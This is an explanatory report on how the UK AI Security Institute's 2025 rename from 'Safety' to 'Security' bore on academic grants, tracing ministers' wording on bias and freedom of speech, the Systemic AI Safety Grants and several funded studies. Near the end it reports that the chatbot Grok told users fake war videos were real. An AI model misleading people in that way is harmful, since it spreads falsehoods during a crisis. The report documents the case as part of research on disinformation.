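# What the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 rename changed for academics seeking funding

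## The institute, its grants and the route from remit to award

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the UK government's research body for the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test advanced AI systems, often before their release, and brief ministers and allied governments on what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, making the Frontier AI Taskforce a permanent body, and renamed it on 14 February 2025. The same day, DSIT said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Bias here means systematic differences in how an AI system treats groups of people, such as a higher error rate for one ethnic group.

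The statement mattered to university researchers because the institute also gives grants. Most of its budget pays for its own staff and testing, and AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff. It also reports more than £15m in grant funding for outside research. If ministers drop a subject, research on it could in principle lose that funding, but this depends on several decisions made by different people at different times.

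### The founding statement

Bias was part of the institute's purpose from its first day. In its 2 November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

DSIT's longer policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), turned the promise into a plan of work. Early tests would probably cover four areas: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a system's own protections, and loss of control. Among the effects on society, DSIT listed biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. It also suggested that the institute might build tools, such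 as techniques for finding bias in training data.

The paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating almost any harm from AI, including psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Under these definitions, a recruitment tool that marks down women is a safety problem, but a security problem only if somebody has tampered with it. DSIT put both safety and security within the institute's scope in 2023. By 2025, when the institute was renamed, ministers were using "security" more broadly, to include crime and national security, but that sense does not obviously cover the recruitment tool either.

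Officials and advisers outside the press office also held the broad view. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the 2023 AI Safety Summit where the institute was launched, told a House of Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias by an AI a safety risk.

Still, the founding paper gave bias a modest place. DSIT said the institute would concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. For societal effects, it expected to build on existing work, and it named the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research charity), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and two research programmes, Responsible AI UK and Bridging Responsible AI Divides. A reader in 2023 could fairly have concluded that bias was in scope but that the institute did not plan to lead on it.

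### In-house work on bias before 2025

The institute published its own two-part bias study in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (9 February 2024).

In the first, staff repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on systems that generate images from text. They ran the original prompts through a wider range of newer models and kept the first 12 images from each model. Picture quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When prompted for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

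For the second part, which was new, staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. They set up a language model as the user's "friend", as some companion apps do, and had it recommend a main career. They chose careers because the harm from biased advice could be measured in lost earnings. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

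That gap is striking, but it comes from one example with one unnamed model. AISI cautioned that these were demonstrations meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not robust evaluations. Staff had prepared them for the November 2023 summit, so the institute's bias study was largely done by the time the institute opened.

The institute then turned towards other social questions. On the same page, it announced a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on how people feel and on what they come to believe. It had just hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its societal work. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, described that work in the progress report *AI Safety Institute* as measuring how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use them for. The description does not mention discrimination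 between groups.

Very little societal research followed that year. In May 2024 the institute released its first technical results on publicly available models, and AISI's *Our fourth progress report* lists their subjects as cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards (measures to stop a model being misused) and autonomous systems. Apart from the February page, only one of the AISI blog's 23 entries for 2024 reports a study of AI's effects on people, a September post on whether people want AI systems to behave more like humans. In November, *Our First Year*, a review by the director, Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models and still listed "impacts on society" among its test areas. But the review did not mention bias, and it said the institute concentrated on the gravest risks.

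The blog may not list every academic paper by the institute's staff, and the institute keeps many of its test results private, so someone there may have continued testing for bias without publishing. On the public evidence, though, the institute had published nothing new on bias for about twelve months when ministers ruled out such research and dropped the formal commitment to it in February 2025. For academics who study bias, the announcement's effect on grants mattered more.

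### How the UK pays for university research

Most public research grants in the UK come from bodies other than the institute. UKTN's *UKRI launches its first-ever AI strategy* (2026) describes UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) as the country's largest public research funder. UKRI contains seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computer science, matters most for technical AI research. Other councils cover the social sciences and the humanities, which include much of the research on discrimination. UKRI also contains Innovate UK, which mainly helps companies develop products and services. Academics usually join its projects as partners of a firm.

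A university applying for a grant works out the full economic cost of the project, which the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing* defines as all direct and indirect costs, including space, central services, depreciation and a contribution to the university's infrastructure. Under the rules in UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*, EPSRC pays 80% of that figure and the university has to find the rest. For a project with a full cost of £250,000, EPSRC pays £200,000 and the university £50,000.

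In practice, universities recover on average only about 70% of the full cost of work funded by the research councils, according to *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants*. At that rate, the university's share of the same project would rise to £75,000. The University of Reading tells its staff that government departments, by contrast, should pay 100%. The institute belongs to a department, so one of its grants could be worth more to a university than a council grant of the same size, depending on the terms of the call.

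### The institute's budget beside its grants

The institute is small next to UKRI. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66m in 2025/26 and £60m in each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. Over the same period, UKRI's budget rises from £8.8bn to almost £10bn a year. The money UKRI aims directly at AI comes to £1.6bn for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400m a year, more than six times the institute's planned annual budget. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Budget of 28 October 2026 included a further £120m for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) linked this money to testing, research and technical standards.

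Within that budget, grants take up the smaller part. The institute has run three schemes:

- The Systemic AI Safety Grants, for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI in use, were worth £8.5m in total, with £4m for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.
- The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, had £5m, the UK government announced.
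- The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It had reached £27m by February 2026, by the count on the AISI blog, but that total includes money from partners.

DSIT's budget line does not separate grants from salaries and computing, but the three totals set a rough ceiling on the grants' share. If the institute had paid for everything itself, including its partners' contributions, and had spent it all in 2025/26 and 2026/27, the grants would have cost it £40.5m, just under a third of the original £126m budget for those two financial years. The true share must be lower, because other organisations paid for part of the Alignment Project and the first scheme began before 2025/26.

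The institute's first two schemes offered up to £200,000 per project, enough to employ a researcher for a couple of years. But a change in what the institute funds affects only a small share of public research money, and a researcher it turns down may be able to apply to a much larger funder.

### Four steps from remit to award

A topic becomes paid work at the institute in four steps.

1. Ministers set the remit, which is their statement of what the institute is for. They can change it by announcement, because the institute is part of a department and has no founding law of its own. Plans for one existed in November 2024, when Ilott and Leung wrote that the government meant to put the institute on a statutory footing.
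2. The institute's staff write a research agenda, a list of the risks and solutions they intend to work on. The institute published its agenda on 6 May 2025.
3. Staff publish a call, an invitation to apply for grants that fixes the scope, who may apply and how assessors will judge the proposals. Any subject that the text allows is a fundable topic, even if no project on it ever wins.
4. Assessors select the awards. On the Challenge Fund, according to AISI's *Grants* page, applicants first sent in a short expression of interest. Those who got through then worked with a member of the institute's research staff on a full proposal, and payment began only after both sides had signed an agreement.

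None of these steps determines the next. Staff can leave a subject off the agenda and still write a call broad enough to include it. Assessors can reject every proposal on a subject that the call expressly invites, or may receive none. Practice can also change while the remit stays the same. Bias remained one of the institute's stated concerns throughout 2024, but its own staff published no new research on it after February.

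Timing can also prevent a new remit from affecting awards, and the institute's first grant scheme is the clearest example. Applications closed on 26 November 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a plan to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025 and make the formal awards in February. Ministers announced the new remit on 14 February, eleven weeks after applications had closed. Applicants had responded to a call that staff drafted while the institute still had "safety" in its name, and if the assessors kept to the timetable, they had already chosen the winners. The new remit could have affected the result only if there was a delay, and the institute did not publish the list of winners until 3 April.

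## The February 2025 rename and what ministers said it changed

The government explained the new name in four texts over ten days. On 14 February 2025, DSIT issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same day, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, gave a speech at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, and the government published it as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Kyle (2025) also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

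Neither Kyle nor his department mentioned grants in any of the four. Academics who wanted to know whether the institute would still pay for research on bias had to work it out from general remarks about its focus, and the remarks varied.

### The wording

| Text | On bias and freedom of speech | On how much was changing |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change" |
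| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | The change fits "what most people would expect" |
| Kyle, written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias | The name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on" |
| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" | The change fits "public expectations" |

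In the press release, DSIT called the day's news a "reset" and the institute "revitalised", but Kyle promised that its work would stay the same. Hogarth, the chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start".

The written statement has the weakest wording of the four. Work that does not centre on a subject may still include it. Kyle's disclaimer also covers only *deciding* what counts as bias, not measuring it. When the institute's staff compared the careers that a model recommended to richer and poorer teenagers, they reported the gap but did not rule on how large a gap the law should allow. They could repeat that experiment without contradicting the written statement.

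The letter is firmer than the written statement but also vaguer, because "issues such as" leaves the list open. A researcher working on AI and privacy, or AI and pay, could not tell from it whether ministers had set those subjects aside too. The difference in wording probably does not reflect a difference in policy. The letter repeats a long sentence of the press release almost word for word, and the written statement borrows its phrasing from the Munich speech, so the drafters may have started from different texts. Even in the letter, Kyle did not tell the institute to turn away work on bias.

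### Removed, or never the focus?

Many readers took the announcement to mean that ministers had removed subjects from the institute's remit. The Independent's reporter wrote that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, which implies that it once did, but DSIT had not used those words. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, goes further and treats bias, discrimination and broader societal harms as excluded from the institute's scope. Kyle and Hogarth, by contrast, said the new name merely described what the institute already did.

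Some of the government's wording supports the first reading. DSIT announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the UK's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, Kyle said instead in the written statement that they "will continue to be a driving principle".

The institute also edited its website. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cited a comparison by Politico. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, deleted references to "unequal outcomes" and to harming individual welfare, and replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public safe and secure. These deliberate edits are hard to reconcile with the claim that its priorities had "always" been the same.

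The second reading rests mainly on the institute's earlier work. It had published no new study of bias for about a year, and its 2024 test results dealt with other subjects. Ayesha Bhatti, head of digital policy for the UK and EU at the Center for Data Innovation, criticised the rename but also saw continuity. In the think tank's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she complained that the government was "doubling down" on the institute's existing focus on narrow AI risk. She wanted the institute to spread good practice in using AI, and she had no reason to help Kyle's case.

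The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a third account a year later, when Onwurah asked him at a session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) why the name had changed. He cautioned that the decision was made before his time and that his information was second-hand. According to the uncorrected transcript, he then said that AI increasingly had implications for national security, and that the institute had "increasingly concentrated its work" on them. He was also sure that the name had helped to attract certain kinds of staff. The institute's published work fits a gradual shift better than a focus that was there from the start.

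Kyle and Hogarth were therefore roughly right about how staff had been spending their time but wrong about the remit, since the government had named bias in its founding promise. Their defence is also weaker for grants than for in-house testing. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on societal topics. University researchers could therefore lose a source of funding even if the institute's own testers lost nothing.

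The remit also remains easy to change. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. He replied that he had seen no reason to reform its design but would keep the question under review.

### What "freedom of speech" could cover

Ministers did not define "freedom of speech" in any of the four texts. The phrase is odd in a discussion of AI risks because freedom of speech is a right, not a harm. DSIT presumably meant the disputes about speech that AI provokes, which span several fields of research.

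Research on content moderation is an obvious candidate. It covers which posts a platform's software removes and which requests a chatbot refuses. Research on political slant is another, since a model might describe one party's policies more favourably than another's. In political argument "bias" often means this kind of slant, which could explain why DSIT put the two terms together. But Kyle clearly had the unequal treatment of groups in mind as well, because he spoke of "bias or discrimination" in Munich and on 24 February said his department dealt with such matters through a fairness programme.

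It is harder to tell where misinformation falls. The government's founding promise of 2023 paired it with bias, but in 2025 DSIT paired bias with freedom of speech instead. On the day of Kyle's speech, the US Vice President, JD Vance, told the same conference that free speech was "in retreat" in Britain and across Europe. He also called "misinformation" and "disinformation" ugly, Soviet-era words, according to the text in Franke (2025), *Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions*. His speech is not evidence of what DSIT meant by "freedom of speech", but it shows that the phrase could be read to cover misinformation research, since anyone who agrees with Vance may regard a study of how AI spreads false claims as a step towards censorship.

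Kyle's other remarks suggest the opposite. In the press release he promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A hostile state that floods an election campaign with AI-written stories seems to fit that description. On the wording alone, a proposal to study that state's propaganda looks safe, but one to study whether chatbots should correct their users' false beliefs looks doubtful, even though the two projects might run nearly the same experiments on persuasion.

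### New work, and the risks that stayed

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would research crime and security problems jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. DSIT's main example was child sexual abuse images. The team would look for ways to stop abusers from making them with AI, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of AI-generated abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which attackers stole $25m by using a live deepfake to pose as bank officials on a video call. The institute's 2023 plan had already covered AI abilities that could help criminals.

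DSIT also announced closer work with defence and cyber bodies. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and work alongside the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It is unclear how much of this was new. Kyle said on 14 February that the institute "will collaborate" with the defence laboratory, but wrote in a letter ten days later that the institute's staff were already doing so.

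Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Anyone can download open models, while developers keep closed ones on their own servers. He told the conference that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

DSIT's press release listed only dangers from people misusing AI: weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Some readers concluded that ministers had set aside the risk of people losing control of AI. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is (*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, 2025).

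They were wrong about the remit, though their mistake was understandable given the press release. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. In both texts of 24 February he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves".

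So the word "security" cannot alone explain which problems ministers kept and which they set aside. They kept the risk of a model slipping out of human control and set aside biased recruitment tools, though neither problem requires an attacker. Their stated test was seriousness, but they did not explain how they had applied it, or why fraud passed and discrimination did not.

### The political setting

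The rename came in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the UK and the US declined to sign the final declaration. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. President Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's 2023 order on AI guardrails, which covered civil liberties among other things. In the same press release as the rename, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to explore uses of AI in public services and science. A separate government team, the Sovereign AI unit, arranged the agreement.

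Some commentators inferred a motive from this sequence. Transformer told its readers to see the rename primarily as an attempt to please Trump, and Meyer saw a strategy of aligning with Washington. The timing is suggestive, but neither cited an official or a document as evidence. Vance's Munich speech cannot have prompted the decision, because Meyer's article on the rename first appeared just after midnight, London time, on the day Vance spoke. His earlier remarks in Paris could have influenced it.

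Transformer also defended the change on its merits. It argued that US Republicans had blocked an entire policy package that combined AI ethics with catastrophic risk because they disliked one part of it, and that separating the two would make work on catastrophic risk easier to defend. British ministers may have reasoned this way, but they did not say so. Kyle said the public expected an institute of this kind to work on security, but he cited no evidence for this.

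### The criticism and the reply

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the opposite claim about the public, calling the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects" in comments reported in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He welcomed fast action on criminal misuse but was deeply concerned that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. That overstates DSIT's wording, but his larger complaint still stands. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through the institute, and it was unclear who would now do so. He added that there was still a need to understand AI's broader effects on inequalities, jobs and the environment.

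Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, The Independent reported. In the same article, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, argued that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would make the decisions about that data instead.

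Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, objected to the prospect of advanced AI in defence, where adversaries could exploit the models' cyber weaknesses or extract sensitive data from them. She did not mention bias. She welcomed the AI Security Institute's apparent interest in these risks but feared that superficial tests would make unsafe systems look safe. She argued that evaluators should work independently of industry partnerships.

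Kyle did not answer that point. In the written statement, he presented the institute's partnerships with leading AI companies as a strength, because they let the government test new models.

Kyle did say who would deal with bias, a question Meyer had put to the government on the day of the rename without getting a reply before publication. He wrote on 24 February that his department was handling it elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. But on 1 July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the challenge had "recently concluded".

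In July 2026 the government moved the institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and shared out DSIT's other responsibilities, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Misinformation and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The government did not name a department to take on bias in AI.

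## The Systemic AI Safety Grants, written before the rename and announced after it

The institute's first grant scheme is the best available baseline for judging what the rename did. Staff wrote the call in 2024, when the institute still counted bias among its concerns, and published the list of winners in April 2025, seven weeks after ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. None of the 20 winning projects has bias as its main subject, which suggests that the rename alone did not push bias out of the institute's grants. The 2024 call partly explains the absence.

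### From Seoul to the list of winners

Michelle Donelan, Technology Secretary in the last Conservative government, announced the scheme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. She meant it to broaden the institute's remit to the effects of AI on society, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Until then, staff had concentrated on how AI models themselves could cause harm. After Labour won the general election that July, her successor, Peter Kyle, inherited the scheme. He opened it to applicants in October with a statement about the need for public trust in AI, and announced the institute's narrower focus four months later.

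| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Donelan announces up to £8.5m in grants |
| 15 October 2024 | Applications open for a first phase worth £4m |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close |
| Mid-December 2024 | Applicants due to hear whether they are on the shortlist |
| 9 January 2025 | Shortlisted applicants' detailed budgets due |
| Mid-January 2025 | Final decision due |
| 5 February 2025 | Grants due to start |
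| 14 February 2025 | Ministers rename the institute |
| 3 April 2025 | The institute publishes the 20 winners |

The dates marked "due" come from the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, a notice on the government's grant-finding website. The notice put the final decision about two weeks earlier than the end-of-January date in the October press release, but both dates fell before the rename.

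The decisions may have come later than planned, and the April announcement does not show when the institute made them. However, a version of the AI Security Institute's grants page that still listed an 11 March 2025 webinar as upcoming also described 20 projects as selected and "currently in the delivery period". If the page was up to date, the projects were running within four weeks of the rename. Staff could have revised the list in that time, but they would have had to undo decisions already due in January. Most likely, they chose the projects under the old remit and announced them under the new one.

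### What the call allowed

Applicants could study how society's systems are vulnerable to frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), gather the data needed to address those weaknesses, or test ways to make the systems more resilient. The time horizon was two to five years. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, describes this scope as "deliberately broad".

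The main exclusion was work on models themselves. The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrated this with AI-generated misinformation. Retraining a model to make fewer false statements was out of scope, but finding ways to build users' trust in genuine digital content, even while AI output remains unreliable, was in scope.

Under that wording, nobody could have won a grant simply to test a model for bias. The institute's own career-advice experiment would have been ineligible. The scheme therefore excluded this kind of research from the start, before the rename in February 2025.

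Academics could still approach bias through the places where people use AI. The institute suggested 15 areas of work, five that cut across society and ten in particular sectors, and bias or fairness came up in three of the sectors:

- In the emergency services, staff listed "the reinforcement of societal biases" among the risks, next to sending help to the wrong places and failures during a crisis.
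- On transport, they asked whether AI systems had biases that affected urban planning or access to services, and how to reduce them.
- In law, they wanted ways for lawyers and others to help design AI tools that would increase "understanding, access, and fairness".

The finance example also mentioned unfair pricing, but alongside collusion and insider trading, so the concern was probably firms' market conduct more than their treatment of different groups. None of the five cross-cutting areas mentioned bias, though one included the question of how insurers could better price continuing harms to "specific communities". A researcher on discrimination might have used that as an opening.

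The restriction to frontier AI was also an obstacle for research on algorithmic discrimination, much of which concerns older and simpler systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or matches faces. A proposal on one of these systems would have needed some link to newer models. But staff told applicants that the list was not exhaustive and encouraged them to propose other problems. A well-argued proposal on, say, AI in recruitment across a whole industry would have been eligible.

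The call was much more open to other social research. Staff invited work on trust in democratic processes, on how teaching should adapt to AI, and on how to make workers "across the income range" more valuable instead of replacing them. They also asked how existing differences in power affect people's reliance on AI. The government's own example of a suitable project, given in May 2024, was curbing fake images and misinformation by intervening on the platforms that spread them. This is content moderation research, which may be one of the subjects ministers had in mind nine months later when they ruled out a focus on freedom of speech.

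After the rename, the AI Security Institute kept its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* online, with the new name at the top of the page and the sentences on bias and fairness unchanged. Staff had removed a reference to "unequal outcomes" elsewhere on the website. Little can be inferred from the difference, because applications had closed and staff had little reason to revise the guidance.

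### Who could apply, and on what terms

The lead applicant had to work for an organisation in the UK. Universities registered with UKRI qualified, as did businesses, charities and public bodies that could lawfully receive a government subsidy. Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, but could not take over if the UK lead stepped down. At most 30% of a grant's total cost could go to international partners. Each person could lead one application and co-lead one more. The institute set no limit on applications per university and invited people from every field and career stage.

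The institute made these awards under UKRI's standard terms and referred academics to EPSRC's guidance on costs, so the funding was less generous than a grant from a government department might have been. It told applicants that it would normally pay 80% of the full cost of subcontracted work. If the same rate applied to the universities themselves, they had to cover the remaining 20%.

Teams had to spend the grant within 12 months, with no extensions except in exceptional circumstances under equality law. That is a short time for research with people. A sociologist can easily take half a year to get ethical approval, hire a researcher and gain a workplace's trust before the first interview, whereas a computer scientist with a working laboratory can begin testing almost at once.

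Award holders also had to send quarterly progress reports, attend workshops and release any software as open source. The institute could suspend payments if the reports were missing or poor, or if a team neglected UKRI's rules on research security. None of the scheme's extra conditions allowed the institute to stop a project because ministers had changed their priorities.

### Selection

More than 300 teams applied, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the review. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, and an expert panel then judged the shortlist on merit and likely impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. The institute chose the 20 winners.

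At most 27% of applicants therefore reached the shortlist, and 24% of shortlisted applicants won a grant. Overall, fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded. If every winner received the maximum, the awards totalled the £4m set aside for the first phase.

The institute had warned applicants that it might draw lots among some of the proposals at the first stage, a method called partial randomisation. It did not mention a lottery when it announced the grants, so it may not have needed one.

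The institute published the winners but not the subjects of the roughly 280 proposals that failed. Reviewers may have rejected many proposals to study bias, or few academics may have submitted them because they had read the examples and concluded that the institute was looking for something else. A count of applications by topic would settle the question, and EPSRC and Innovate UK had reserved the right to publish anonymised totals.

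### The 20 awards

In its announcement, the institute described seven areas of work without assigning each project to one. The titles make most of them easy to place:

| Area | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors | 7 | Language models in clinics, investment, judicial decisions, autonomous vehicles, hazardous industries, learning from incidents, accountability in the use of AI |
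| Workers and public bodies | 3 | Trade unions, workforce skills, AI in the public sector |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | Agents that operate a computer, agents in telecoms networks, confidential use of models |
| Misinformation | 2 | Disinformation after security incidents, tools for judging whether information is reliable |
| Privacy | 2 | Working out where a photo was taken, smart wearable devices |
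| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Behaviour in games, cooperation in groups |
| AI decision-making | 1 | Choices between options that are hard to compare |

The project on accountability, at the University of East Anglia and the University of Sussex, is the hardest to place.

The projects span a wider mix of disciplines than one would expect from a body known for testing models. Judging by their titles, eight are mainly computing or engineering, and five are mainly about people and organisations, including those on trade unions, incidents and disinformation. The other seven combine the two or could be classed as either. For example, the Oxford roboticist Nick Hawes is working with Ruth Chang, from the university's law faculty, on AI that helps people with life-changing decisions. Hawes says in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*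 that current systems do not engage with the nuances of such choices.

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three, and Edinburgh and King's College London led two each. The other three project leads were the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. Only two projects listed overseas organisations, in Canada and Australia.

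No title contains the words bias, fairness or discrimination, and neither do the institute's descriptions of the seven areas. Some of the projects may still deal with bias. Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh, at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin, won a grant for "ethically informed" safety of AI in the public sector, which would normally involve asking whether a system treats some residents worse than others. The same is true of Ulster University's project on AI agents in judicial decisions. But although the scheme named bias in three of its 15 examples, nobody won a grant with bias as the declared subject. The decisions were probably complete before ministers said anything about it.

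Two of the social projects went well beyond technical work. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads Work for AI Safety, which studies how workers can spot and respond to risks from AI at work. Claudine Tinsman works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, to design ways of monitoring those risks, according to her Queen Mary staff profile. The institute said the work on jobs would also include training union workers in AI risk. A union representative with that training might well check whether scheduling software gives some groups the worst shifts, though neither Queen Mary nor the institute mentions discrimination.

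Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is designing procedures for investigating failures of AI in use and learning from them. Aviation has had a similar system for decades, in which specialists investigate a crash or near miss and airlines and manufacturers elsewhere act on the findings. The proposal fitted the call closely, because staff had asked how people who identify an AI risk could pass the information to those able to deal with it. The procedures could cover discriminatory decisions as well as breakdowns, depending on what Macrae counts as an incident.

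### Published results

The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation has produced the most visible results. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, names the grant scheme as the project's funder and gives early findings on the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. People on both sides had used AI images and video mainly to exaggerate their country's military strength. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that several fake videos were real, including some of missile strikes on Israeli cities.

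The full report followed in February 2026. Horton (2026) wrote in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that Stockwell and colleagues had reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and run a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had helped spread false or harmful content.

One was the aftermath of the Southport murders, when false rumours about the suspect preceded riots in England. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, the researchers traced Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, to a service provider that markets AI-generated content as a source of passive income. This is good evidence that AI content circulated and that people had a financial reason to produce it, but weaker evidence of how much difference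 AI made, because the rumours could have spread without it. The report said only that such tools "could" have an outsized impact.

The recommendations bear directly on the argument about freedom of speech. The researchers wanted the government to set thresholds for stepping in when AI spreads falsehoods during a crisis, and to arrange data-sharing with AI companies so it could act quickly. They asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine the advertising income behind such content. They also wanted chatbots to warn users not to rely on their answers while an incident is unfolding. A year after ministers said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, a project it had funded published detailed advice on what the state should do about false speech online. Framing the work as a matter of public disorder may have helped, but the team chose that framing before the rename.

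Two academic papers probably also came out of the grants, since each matches a funded project's subject and has all three of that project's leads as authors. The first, *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), matches the Oxford and McGill project on reliable information. The researchers built monthly maps of the web, each with more than 40 million sites and about a billion links between them, and collected text from the pages. They then trained models to predict a site's credibility from its text, its links and how both changed over time.

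One test used 11,520 news sites whose expert ratings had been combined into a score from 0 to 1. The model that used all three kinds of information missed the experts' score by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. In a second test, which sorted sites into credible and not credible, accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. That result is weaker evidence about misinformation than it seems, because fewer than 5,000 of the labelled sites came from lists about misinformation. Well over 90% came from collections built to detect phishing, in which criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords.

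The first test is more politically sensitive because some of the experts behind those scores had judged the news sites partly on political bias. The model therefore learned in part from the kind of human judgement that critics of misinformation research distrust. The institute still included the project in its April 2025 announcement and described it as developing tools to help users assess whether content is reliable.

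The other paper, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), matches a privacy project led from Southampton. The team removed the location data from photographs and asked 25 AI models to guess the coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within a kilometre on 61% of 1,000 pictures chosen to resemble social media posts, but within 100 kilometres on fewer than 12% of ordinary street scenes from around the world. Text may explain part of the gap, since about 85% of the social-media-style pictures contained some, such as a shop sign. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

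Grainge and colleagues warned that people could use this ability for stalking, surveillance or discrimination. Their warning is the closest any of these results comes to bias, but it concerns people using the model's answers to discriminate rather than a fault in the answers.

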